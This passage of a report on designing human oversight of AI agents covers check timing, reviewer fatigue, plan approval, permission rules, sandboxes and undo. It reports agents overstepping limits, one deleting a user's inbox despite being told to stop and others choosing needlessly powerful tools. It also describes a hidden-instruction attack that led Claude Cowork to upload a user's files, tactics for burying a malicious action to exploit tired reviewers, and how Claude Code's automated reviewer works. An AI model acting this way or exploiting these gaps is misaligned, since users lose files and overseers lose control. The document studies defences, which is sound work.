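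The rule also accounts only for lost time, so it suits work that someone can redo. An agent that can transfer money or delete the only copy of a file needs a check before it does either, whatever interval the rule gives.

### Timing checks within an agent's task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a more detailed model for agents. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. When something went wrong, people usually followed the same pattern:

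1. Confirm: they compared the final screen with what they expected.
2. Diagnose: they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one.
3. Correct: they told the agent what it should have done.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. But one said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

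The model's inputs are the probability that the agent gets each step right and the time it takes to confirm, diagnose and redo a step. From these it finds the schedule of checks with the shortest expected time to finish the task correctly. It works backwards from the last step. For each point up to which the user might have confirmed the work, it compares every possible place for the next check and keeps the one that gives the lowest expected time. The checks don't have to be evenly spaced, so an unreliable step can be checked sooner. The model assumes that one wrong step makes everything after it wrong, and that a check always shows whether the work so far is right.

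Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent. Everyone did each type of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end:

| Task | Steps | Chance that the agent gets a step right | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |
| All tasks | | | 13.54% |

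Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. An error in the second of 12 steps spoils the ten steps after it, compared with only one for an error in the eleventh.

The saving would probably be smaller in normal use. Each participant also did one task in which the agent made no error, but the comparison seems to exclude these tasks, judging by the published statistics. Extra checks can only add time to a task with no error. At the accuracies in the table, about a third of tasks would be like this. If the extra checks slowed those tasks by about 12 seconds, as they did tasks with late errors, the average saving would fall from 36 seconds to about 20.

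Intermediate checks may also save time while taking more attention. Participants spent 78% of the time waiting for the agent. If the 22% reduction that Zhou and colleagues report for redoing applies to all of this waiting, the checks would have saved about 48 seconds of waiting and 4 seconds of diagnosis but added about 17 seconds of confirming, so people would have spent about 12 seconds more per task looking at the agent's work. That is worthwhile for someone who would otherwise sit and wait, but perhaps not for someone supervising five agents at once.

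The experiment measured time and preference, not harm prevented. In the model, a wrong item in a shopping basket and an email to the wrong person are equally serious if they take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions. Their first study also casts doubt on the assumption that a check always reveals an error, because people failed to identify one in 5 of its 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel bookings, where it was unclear what counted as wrong. In the other three, people saw that the cooking game had gone wrong but couldn't find the step that caused the problem.

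### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each request. An automated reviewer gives every proposed action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. After ℓ requests, the chance that the person catches a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their reliability starts to fall. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests, and then their reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request. It reaches 50% at the 50th request and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

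If the system sends the person too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through by itself. If it sends too many, the person is tired by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 actions and found the lowest share of dangerous actions that got past both:

| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the person sees everything |
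|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation, and no person reviewed any of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says that the result follows directly from it. He also wrote the labels and deliberately chose difficult actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. The order of the actions also affects the result. When the person saw everything and C was 25, the formula would let through about 52% of the dangerous actions in random order, compared with 57% in the table.

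Dangerous actions are much rarer in normal use, but by the same formula, a person may still catch more of them when sent fewer requests. Suppose that 10 of 200 requests in a session are dangerous and C is 25. A person who sees all 200 in random order catches about 3.8 of the 10. If a filter removes 160 requests, including 2 dangerous ones, the person catches 7.5 of the remaining 8. The filter helps as long as it keeps more than 4 of the 10. A filter that chose 40 requests at random would keep only 2 dangerous ones on average, so the person would catch fewer than with no filter.

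Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer never errs is unrealistic, but it doesn't affect the best share of actions to send for review. If the reviewer were only a fifth as reliable at every point, they would catch a fifth as many dangerous actions at every threshold, so the same threshold would still be best. The best share depends on how steeply reliability falls.

An attacker could exploit a steep fall by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with C = 25, a policy that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer lets the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sends 26% stops the attack until there have been about 100 harmless actions. This only delays the problem, because the attacker can add more.

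### Learning when to hand a case to a person

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. The basic rule is to hand over a case when the person is at least as likely as the system to get it right. Early methods treated the person's accuracy as fixed, regardless of how many cases the person had already seen.

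*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy depends on workload. The simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then tires. Every case the system, FALCON, hands over adds to the expert's workload, so FALCON learns to save some of the expert's attention for later. The designers also set upper and lower limits on the share of cases the expert sees.

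On four collections of images, FALCON was about one to three percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method, averaged over different ways of dividing the work. The advantage depended on how quickly the expert tired. When FALCON was tested on the same fatigue pattern it had trained on, it was 5 points ahead with an expert who tired rapidly, but less than 1 point ahead with one who hardly tired.

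Zhang and colleagues simulated the experts, but they also used a fatigue curve from real readers of breast X-rays, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. They lost about 0.12 percentage points per reading, compared with 2 points per request in Turan's model. With a decline this slow, it would probably be best to show the person nearly all of Turan's 125 actions. Approval requests may tire people faster than reading X-rays does, since refusals by Anthropic's testers fell by about two thirds over a session. Turan's curve alone is therefore not a sound basis for choosing a limit on requests.

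The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session, rather than assuming a particular curve, and then adjusts to the person's recent record. The researchers tested it with the accuracy patterns of three people who had labelled pictures of animals and vehicles. It improved accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points over a method that ignored time. When the researchers replayed each person's 200 actual answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from the learned pattern. Withholding the person's recent results lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points, but these results mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern.

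A simpler approach is to give each person a quota. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) applies this to fraud alerts on bank account applications. Its system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given alert correctly, then divides each batch among the analysts and an automatic classifier to keep the expected cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's quota. Without quotas, an analyst who was best at every kind of alert would receive all of them. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It assumes that analysts don't tire within their quota, so someone still has to choose a quota at which this is roughly true.

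These methods are harder to apply to an agent's actions than to pictures or fraud alerts. When the system decides that a person is too tired to label an X-ray, it supplies its own label. If it handles an agent's commands the same way, a command runs on the system's judgment alone, which may be the judgment that needed checking. Pausing the agent until the person has rested or a colleague is free may be safer. Mou and colleagues likewise warn that handing more cases to the model reduces human oversight just when the model may be wrong, and that employers could misuse records of workers' accuracy to monitor them.

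### Reviewing a random sample

A team with a fixed amount of review time can review the riskiest actions or a random sample. Suppose an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its reviewers can check 100. A random sample of 100 will include a harmful action about once every ten days. If an automatic risk score places six of the ten harmful actions in its top 100, reviewers who check those 100 will see six a day.

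The score is therefore much better for catching harm, but reviewers who rely on it alone will never learn about the other four. A random sample of the remaining actions can reveal such misses. Each day, the team might review the 80 actions with the highest scores and 20 chosen at random from the rest. After a month they would have sampled 600 lower-scoring actions. If they found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of all lower-scoring actions were harmful, provided they recognised every harmful action they saw.

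A rate of 0.5% would still allow about 50 harmful actions a day. To show that the rate was below 0.04%, or about four a day, the team would need to check roughly 7,500 samples and find no harmful actions, which would take just over a year. Random sampling, like audits of a team's understanding of its code, reveals common failures quickly but takes much longer to rule out rare ones.

Sampling riskier actions more often can work better than giving every action an equal chance of review. To estimate the overall rate of harm, a team then has to weight each reviewed action by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an action with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 actions.

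Randomness also helps a team learn about its reviewers. An analyst who receives only difficult cases will look less accurate than an equally skilled colleague who receives easier ones. Alves and colleagues assigned alerts to their simulated analysts at random while collecting the system's training data. In the system Mou and colleagues describe, a person's accuracy can be measured only on the cases the system hands over. If it stops handing cases to someone who is tired, it can't detect that they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest handing over occasional cases to check.

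### What data the tiring-reviewer model needs

Turan calls for a human study to fit r(ℓ), and Mou and colleagues ask for data from real working sessions over longer periods. Anthropic's test can't supply the curve, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. A suitable study would have these features:

- Each reviewer sees several planted dangerous requests at random points in a session, so that researchers can compare the same person when fresh and when tired.
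- The researchers also know which requests are harmless, so that they can calculate d′ as well as the catch rate.
- Some reviewers get the same number of requests over a longer time. This would separate the effect of the number of requests from that of the hours worked.
- Reviewers take breaks of different lengths and return on later days, because Turan's formula includes no recovery.
- The requests vary in difficulty, since reading a long script probably uses more of a person's capacity than approving a search.

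Such a study is feasible. Estimating a catch rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 planted requests, so estimating it separately for five stages of a session would take 500. If 2% of requests were planted, reviewers would have to answer 25,000 in total, which would take about 139 hours at 20 seconds each. Fifty people could do that in five sessions of 100 requests, each lasting about half an hour. Testing breaks, slower schedules and different kinds of request would need more people. Answers from the same person also tend to be alike, so the estimates would be somewhat less precise than calculated here.

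The result would show whether limiting requests is the right remedy. If reviewers catch 80% of dangerous actions at first but only 20% later, a daily limit could prevent many misses. If they start near Anthropic's 17%, they would miss most dangerous actions even when fresh, and the team would do better to change what the requests show or stop relying on them.

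## Splitting a decision between stages, rules and people

Besides limiting the number of approval requests, a designer can divide the decision to approve. A user might approve an agent's plan and then check only the actions that depart from it, write standing rules that decide some cases in advance, or share the decision with a second person. Each of these can save attention or catch more errors, but each can also leave nobody responsible for part of the decision.

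### Approving the plan first

Suppose an agent needs 60 actions to organise a business trip. With plan approval, it first lists eight steps, which the user approves or changes. Software then allows any action that fits the plan and sends the user a request for any that doesn't. If three actions depart from the plan, the user answers four requests, including the plan approval, instead of 60. Planning together also helps the user and the agent settle what the task requires. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers, agents working alone often fill gaps in their instructions wrongly.

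Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests, and Anthropic suggests this is because they scrutinise plans more. The difference shows that people don't approve plans automatically. But a developer may reject a plan to get a different design or a smaller change, so the higher rate isn't evidence that people are better at finding dangerous steps. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work because the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

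Suppose 10 plans in 1,000 contain a dangerous step, and users reject 390 plans for reasons unrelated to danger. By chance, they would reject about four of the ten dangerous plans. Their catch rate would be 39%, nearly three times that of Anthropic's testers, but their false alarm rate would also be 39%, so d′ would be zero. Plans revised after a rejection might still contain the same dangerous steps.

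He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people improve an agent's plans. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks with a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5, an older language model. Three of its plans had flaws and three were correct. Some participants could edit the plans, some could supervise the execution step by step, some could do both and some neither. The table compares the two groups that did not supervise the execution. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5:

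| Task | Plan quality, unedited | Plan quality, after editing | Correct results, unedited | Correct results, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Flight booking | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

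Editing clearly improved only the currency plan, which had put two transactions in one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction unless the participant split the step, and few did. Editing made the correct plans worse, since they left nothing to improve. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times, so some may have removed details the assistant needed later. Planning also increased their mental workload and frustration. In the task results, only the gain in the currency task and the loss in the alarm task were statistically reliable.

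Participants could hardly tell good plans from bad ones. Averaged over the tasks, those who couldn't edit the plans trusted 87% of the flawed ones and 87% of the correct ones to produce the right outcome. This comparison slightly understates how well they judged, because the flawed credit card plan usually produced the right outcome.

A correct plan doesn't guarantee correct execution. In the trip task, the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants supervised the execution, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%. He et al. conclude that involving users in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning, but supervising execution clearly improved the result only in this task.

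In the experiment, the assistant had a fully correct plan in 717 tasks and still failed in 235 of them. In about half of these failures, it chose the right action but got a detail wrong. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action. For example, "Pay the electrician's invoice" is a sensible step even if the agent later enters the wrong account number.

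Checking only departures from the plan has a similar weakness. If the software compares only types of action, every payment fits a plan that includes a payment. To detect a wrong payment, it needs a plan that states the recipient and the amount. When nobody knows these in advance, the user needs another check just before the payment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also argues that oversight means little if the person arrives after the change that matters.

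For work that the user can undo, Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a group of related changes and then shows them all at once. This lets the user see how the changes fit together, which separate requests would hide, but the batch has to be short enough to read.

### Supervising by interruption

Some users let an agent run and step in when something looks wrong. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of the practitioners surveyed said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents.

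Experienced users of Claude Code approve more automatically but also interrupt more, according to 2026 Anthropic data reported by the technology news site The Decoder. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn is one round of work by the agent. Anthropic thinks users shift from approving each action to stepping in when necessary.

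Experienced users may have learned when to step in, but the figures have other possible explanations. Users who have turned off approval requests can no longer object by refusing one and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions would rise even if people objected equally often. When Anthropic collected these figures, new users started with a setting that asked for approval. People who disliked the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users stopped the right actions, since some may have interrupted only to add something they forgot to mention.

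A person can interrupt an agent in time only if they are watching it. Several interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they skip the reasoning that agents display, because there is too much of it or it takes too long to read. Even if someone is watching, an agent can delete a folder before they reach the stop button.

Even a quick interruption may fail to stop an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A stop button therefore has to work through software that the agent cannot ignore.

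Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. The action goes ahead if nobody is looking, so a countdown is unsuitable for anything irreversible.

### Standing rules

A user who never wants an agent to publish anything could write a rule once instead of refusing each post. Yan tested such rules in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the agent tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read private messages.

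One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided on only ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, because a model had already allowed the other eight, which were harmless. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

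| | Approve every action | Model selects requests | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rules group and the group with the model was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned the last recruits only to the rules group, so assignment was not fully random. Among people who joined earlier, the 20.1-point gap was larger, at 25 points.

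Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The 35 people in the rules group faced 245 overreach actions in total:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Users had therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. If they had approved the 199 requests at the same rate as the group that saw every action, the rules group would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the other group's 59.6%. The rules group's weaker protection came almost entirely from how often users approved requests, rather than from "allow" rules.

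The experiment doesn't explain why they approved more. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, since they saw fewer requests. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already taken precautions. Some approvals may also have been sensible, because people can welcome an action they didn't ask for. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so. Other approvals contradicted the answers people gave when they judged examples of the actions before the simulated day. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group who had answered "never" later received a request for the same overreach action, and in 24 of them, the person approved it.

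Choosing "ask" was understandable, because a single rule for spending covers both the airport ride that the user requested and the lounge pass that they didn't, so "allow" would permit both and "never" would block both. A narrower rule, such as allowing up to $50 for a taxi, could separate them. But broad categories can't fully explain the choice. Every action that involved private information was overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never".

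The rules may save time over a longer period. People in the rules group each spent about 98 seconds answering requests, which leaves about 31 seconds for writing the rules. If they kept the same rules, later days would take 98 seconds instead of the 142 that people needed to approve every action. But this saving is worth little if they approve more overreach.

Rules also depend on software that recognises which actions they cover. Yan sorted the actions by hand for the experiment, then separately tested a language model that sorted tools by their descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending the model's uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but the user could still approve those cases.

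People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so their ratings gave no sign of the difference in protection.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% get past both. But reviewers often miss the same items, either because those items are hard or because one person follows the other. Let m be each reviewer's miss rate and ρ (rho) the correlation between their misses. The share of harmful items that both miss is:

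joint miss rate = m² + ρm(1 − m)

When ρ is 0 the mistakes are independent, and when it is 1 the reviewers always miss the same items. With m = 0.3, the formula gives:

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Harmful items that pass both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% |

A second reviewer can't make up for a very weak first one. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would together catch about 25% if their misses were independent, or 19.5% if their misses were correlated at ρ = 0.5. Either way, the check would take twice as much reading and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

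These figures assume that either reviewer can stop an action, which also increases false alarms. If each wrongly refuses 5% of harmless actions and their mistakes are independent, together they refuse almost 10%. Requiring both to refuse would reduce this to 0.25%, but the catch rate would fall from 91% to 49%.

Most of the evidence on second reviewers comes from hospitals, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. The 2026 review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, reports that nurses carried out between about half and nearly all of the required checks, depending on the setting. Very few of these were independent. In an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues that the review covers, only about 1% of double-checks were fully independent. Primed checks, in which the second nurse learns the first nurse's answer before checking it, had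 no significant benefit.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes primed checks as "performative at best". Nurses had too little time and too few colleagues for independent checks, and some saw no point in repeating them for a familiar medicine. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is often true, but a nurse who assumes it could miss the day when the dose should have changed.

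The second nurse may not know what to check. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* compared 16 English hospital trusts. At one, the second signature was supposed to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe. Both nurses could sign believing they had followed the policy, even though nobody had checked the pump a second time. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

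The evidence that double-checking prevents errors is weak. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues that found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses double-checked. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the same review as showing that double-checking is ineffective, but two conflicting studies don't establish that.

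*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. That is 29% fewer errors, or about one error avoided for every 1,160 medicines. If a single nurse misses 30% of errors and nothing else differed, an independent second check would have reduced errors by 70%. Under the same assumptions, a reduction of only 29% would mean that the correlation between the two nurses' misses, ρ, was about 0.59.

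Zhao and colleagues recommend concentrating double-checks on high-risk situations. An Italian survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, seems to suggest otherwise. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double-checks were not reliably more likely to report frequent errors than units that double-checked every drug, which would be strange if the checks explained the difference. Some units may have introduced checks for high-risk drugs because they had noticed many errors. The survey also relied on the units' own reports and did not adjust for other differences between them.

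Adding a second reviewer can make a check worse if each person relies on the other. Suppose someone working alone misses 30% of harmful actions, but becomes less careful when a colleague will also check. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the pair catches more than one person working alone until each misses about 55%. If their mistakes are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the pair catches less once each misses more than 42%. Rank can add to the problem, because junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

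Reviewers' mistakes are more independent when each reviewer decides before learning the others' answers, as the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric identifications. Giving reviewers different evidence also helps, because two people who read the same misleading summary are likely to make the same mistake.

### Dividing a payment run

In an untested example, an agent pays 40 suppliers. A finance officer could approve the plan and then each payment, with a manager countersigning every payment from the same screen. Together they would answer 81 requests, and each might assume that the other had compared the account numbers with the suppliers' records.

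A better division starts with a plan that lists every recipient, account and amount. The officer compares it with the invoices, and software blocks any payment that differs from the approved list. A standing rule also blocks payments to accounts whose details have recently changed, until a second person phones the supplier on a number already on file. If two accounts have changed, the run needs three human decisions. The officer is responsible for the list and the second person for the changed accounts, and the call provides evidence the officer didn't have.

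This division works because each answer removes later requests and each person has the evidence to answer their question. It would fail if the rule only sent changed accounts back to the officer to confirm on the same screen, because the officer would have no new evidence. The second person would also add little if they trusted the officer's approval and skipped the call. For a $20 refund that the company can easily recover, this arrangement would probably take more time than it saves.

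## Limiting what the system can do and automating routine checks

Plans, standing rules and second reviewers divide approval requests differently, but people still have to answer many of them. A request is unnecessary if the action can't do serious harm, the user can easily undo it, or software can judge it well enough.

### Narrower permissions

Security engineers limit harm in advance by applying least privilege, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes as giving a program or person only the minimum access needed to complete its stated function. Agents usually get far more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a user who connects an agent to GitHub with a broad type of access token. The agent can then use about 40 tools in every project the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes.

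Agents don't reliably hold back from using this power. The same paper cites tests covering 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to use higher privileges only as a last resort, but a limit enforced outside the agent doesn't depend on whether that training worked.

A limit can apply to a whole tool or to the details of one action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists details such as the recipient, the amount and the file. For example, a system could be allowed to pay one electrician up to $200 instead of being allowed to make any payment with a payment tool.

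In an invented example, a shop owner asks an agent to update the opening hours and the photograph on the shop's website. An agent that asks before every action makes 24 requests. The table adds one limit at a time:

| Limit added | Requests that disappear | Requests left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24 |
| The agent can read and change only the website's folder | 14 to read, edit and preview pages and delete temporary files | 10 |
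| It can download only from one photo library | 4 to search for and download photographs | 6 |
| It works on a test copy of the site, with a separate login | 3 to upload drafts | 3 |
| It can spend up to $20, at the photo library only | 1 to buy a photograph | 2 |
| It can email only the shop's manager | 1 to send a link to the draft | 1 |

The remaining request is to publish the page. The owner should still check the page, because customers will rely on it and none of the limits can detect whether the agent has typed the wrong opening time.

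The limits save attention only if the software refuses forbidden actions without asking. If every refusal leads to a request to lift the limit, the owner soon goes back to clicking Allow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrong refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### What a sandbox does and costs

A sandbox is an environment where a program can run without reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code with two boundaries. Commands can change files only in the folder where the agent is working and connect only to approved servers. Both boundaries are necessary, because a hijacked agent could send out any password it could read if there were no network boundary, or change system files and escape from the sandbox if there were no file boundary.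 Commands run without approval inside the boundaries, and the user gets a request only when a command tries to reach something outside them.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. An agent that made 100 requests an hour would then make 16, and reading them at 20 seconds each would take about 5 minutes instead of 33. If all the eliminated requests were harmless, harmful ones would make up about six times as large a share of the rest, which should make people less likely to miss them. But Anthropic doesn't say how many people or sessions the figure covers, or whether the agents did less damage. Its engineers may also be better than most users at setting up a sandbox.

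According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer who wants to run all of Claude Code in this kind of sandbox has to list the folders it may change and the internet addresses it needs. If the settings file is missing, the sandbox starts anyway with default limits, so a successful start doesn't prove that the developer's settings are in force. Claude Code also has a simpler built-in sandbox, but it restricts only commands, and the agent's file-editing tools run outside it.

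A sandbox that is too strict also blocks legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes sometimes stopped developers' tests and builds. The software then offered to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off.

A sandbox can't detect whether a permitted action serves the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the agent has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic concluded that approving an address gives the agent access to every function available there, and it now blocks requests that carry someone else's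 key.

Many limits that developers want also can't be expressed as fixed rules. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public instruction files that developers had written for Claude Code. A language model identified 870 security rules in them and checked whether a built-in control could enforce each one. Only about 4% to 16% had a matching control, depending on how strictly a match was defined. A control can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" because the rule names a specific command, but it can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because it can't recognise a secret in the agent's work.

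The method found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files, and developers could enforce some of the unmatched ones by writing extra code. Even so, many rules depend on someone's judgment or on the agent following an instruction that nothing enforces.

### Undo instead of a warning

Undo can take less of a user's time than warnings because the user needs it only when something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 files one at a time, including five by mistake. Reading 1,000 confirmation requests at 20 seconds each takes over five and a half hours. Restoring the five files at two minutes each takes ten minutes, but the user must notice the mistakes while the old copies still exist.

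Zhong and colleagues built the file system they proposed, YoloFS, around this idea. A file system is the software that stores and retrieves a computer's files. YoloFS works like this:

1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately (staging). The agent sees the new version, but the original stays as it was.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
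3. If a command tries to read a protected file, such as one containing a password, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret. The user's answer can become a rule for that file, whichever command tries to open it next.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the remaining changes together and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code style checker also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three it accepted the changes as normal, for example when a script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder. YoloFS still held these changes for the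 user to review.

The user could therefore have prevented the damage in all three cases, but the experiment doesn't show that a person would have. Software played the user, and the damage in these cases looked most like ordinary work, so a hurried person might well accept it too. Each project also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a deleted file easy to see, but a real build can change hundreds of files at once.

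Another 112 tasks measured interruptions during routine work, such as copying or deleting one file. These are the average numbers of times the agent had to wait for the user:

| Location of the file | Claude Code | Claude Code with YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the project | 0.8 | 0 |
| Outside the project | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Reached through a link | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| All tasks | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The agent completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. OpenAI's Codex, which tries commands in a sandbox first, also averaged 0.4 interruptions. The count covers only requests that make the agent wait, so it seems to leave out the final review. Adding one review to each of these short tasks would more than cancel the saving. But in a session with hundreds of commands, one review at the end could replace dozens of requests.

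Staging can't reverse an effect that has left the computer. Nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read. A payment may be recoverable, but only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. The shop owner can restore the old web page after publishing a mistake, but some customers may already have turned up at the wrong time. For such actions, a designer can have the agent prepare a draft and leave the final step to a person, or limit who the agent can message and how much it can spend.

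### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Some actions are too varied for a fixed limit and too final for an undo. Anthropic's answer is auto mode, the setting that hands approvals to its automated reviewer. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes the process:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do edits inside the project, which the user can check later by comparing versions.
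2. Other actions, including most commands, go to the reviewer. It first gives a quick yes or no and is inclined to block.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer considers the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running where no user can answer, it stops.

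The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't read the web pages and files the agent has opened, which might contain an attacker's instructions. It therefore lacks some useful evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

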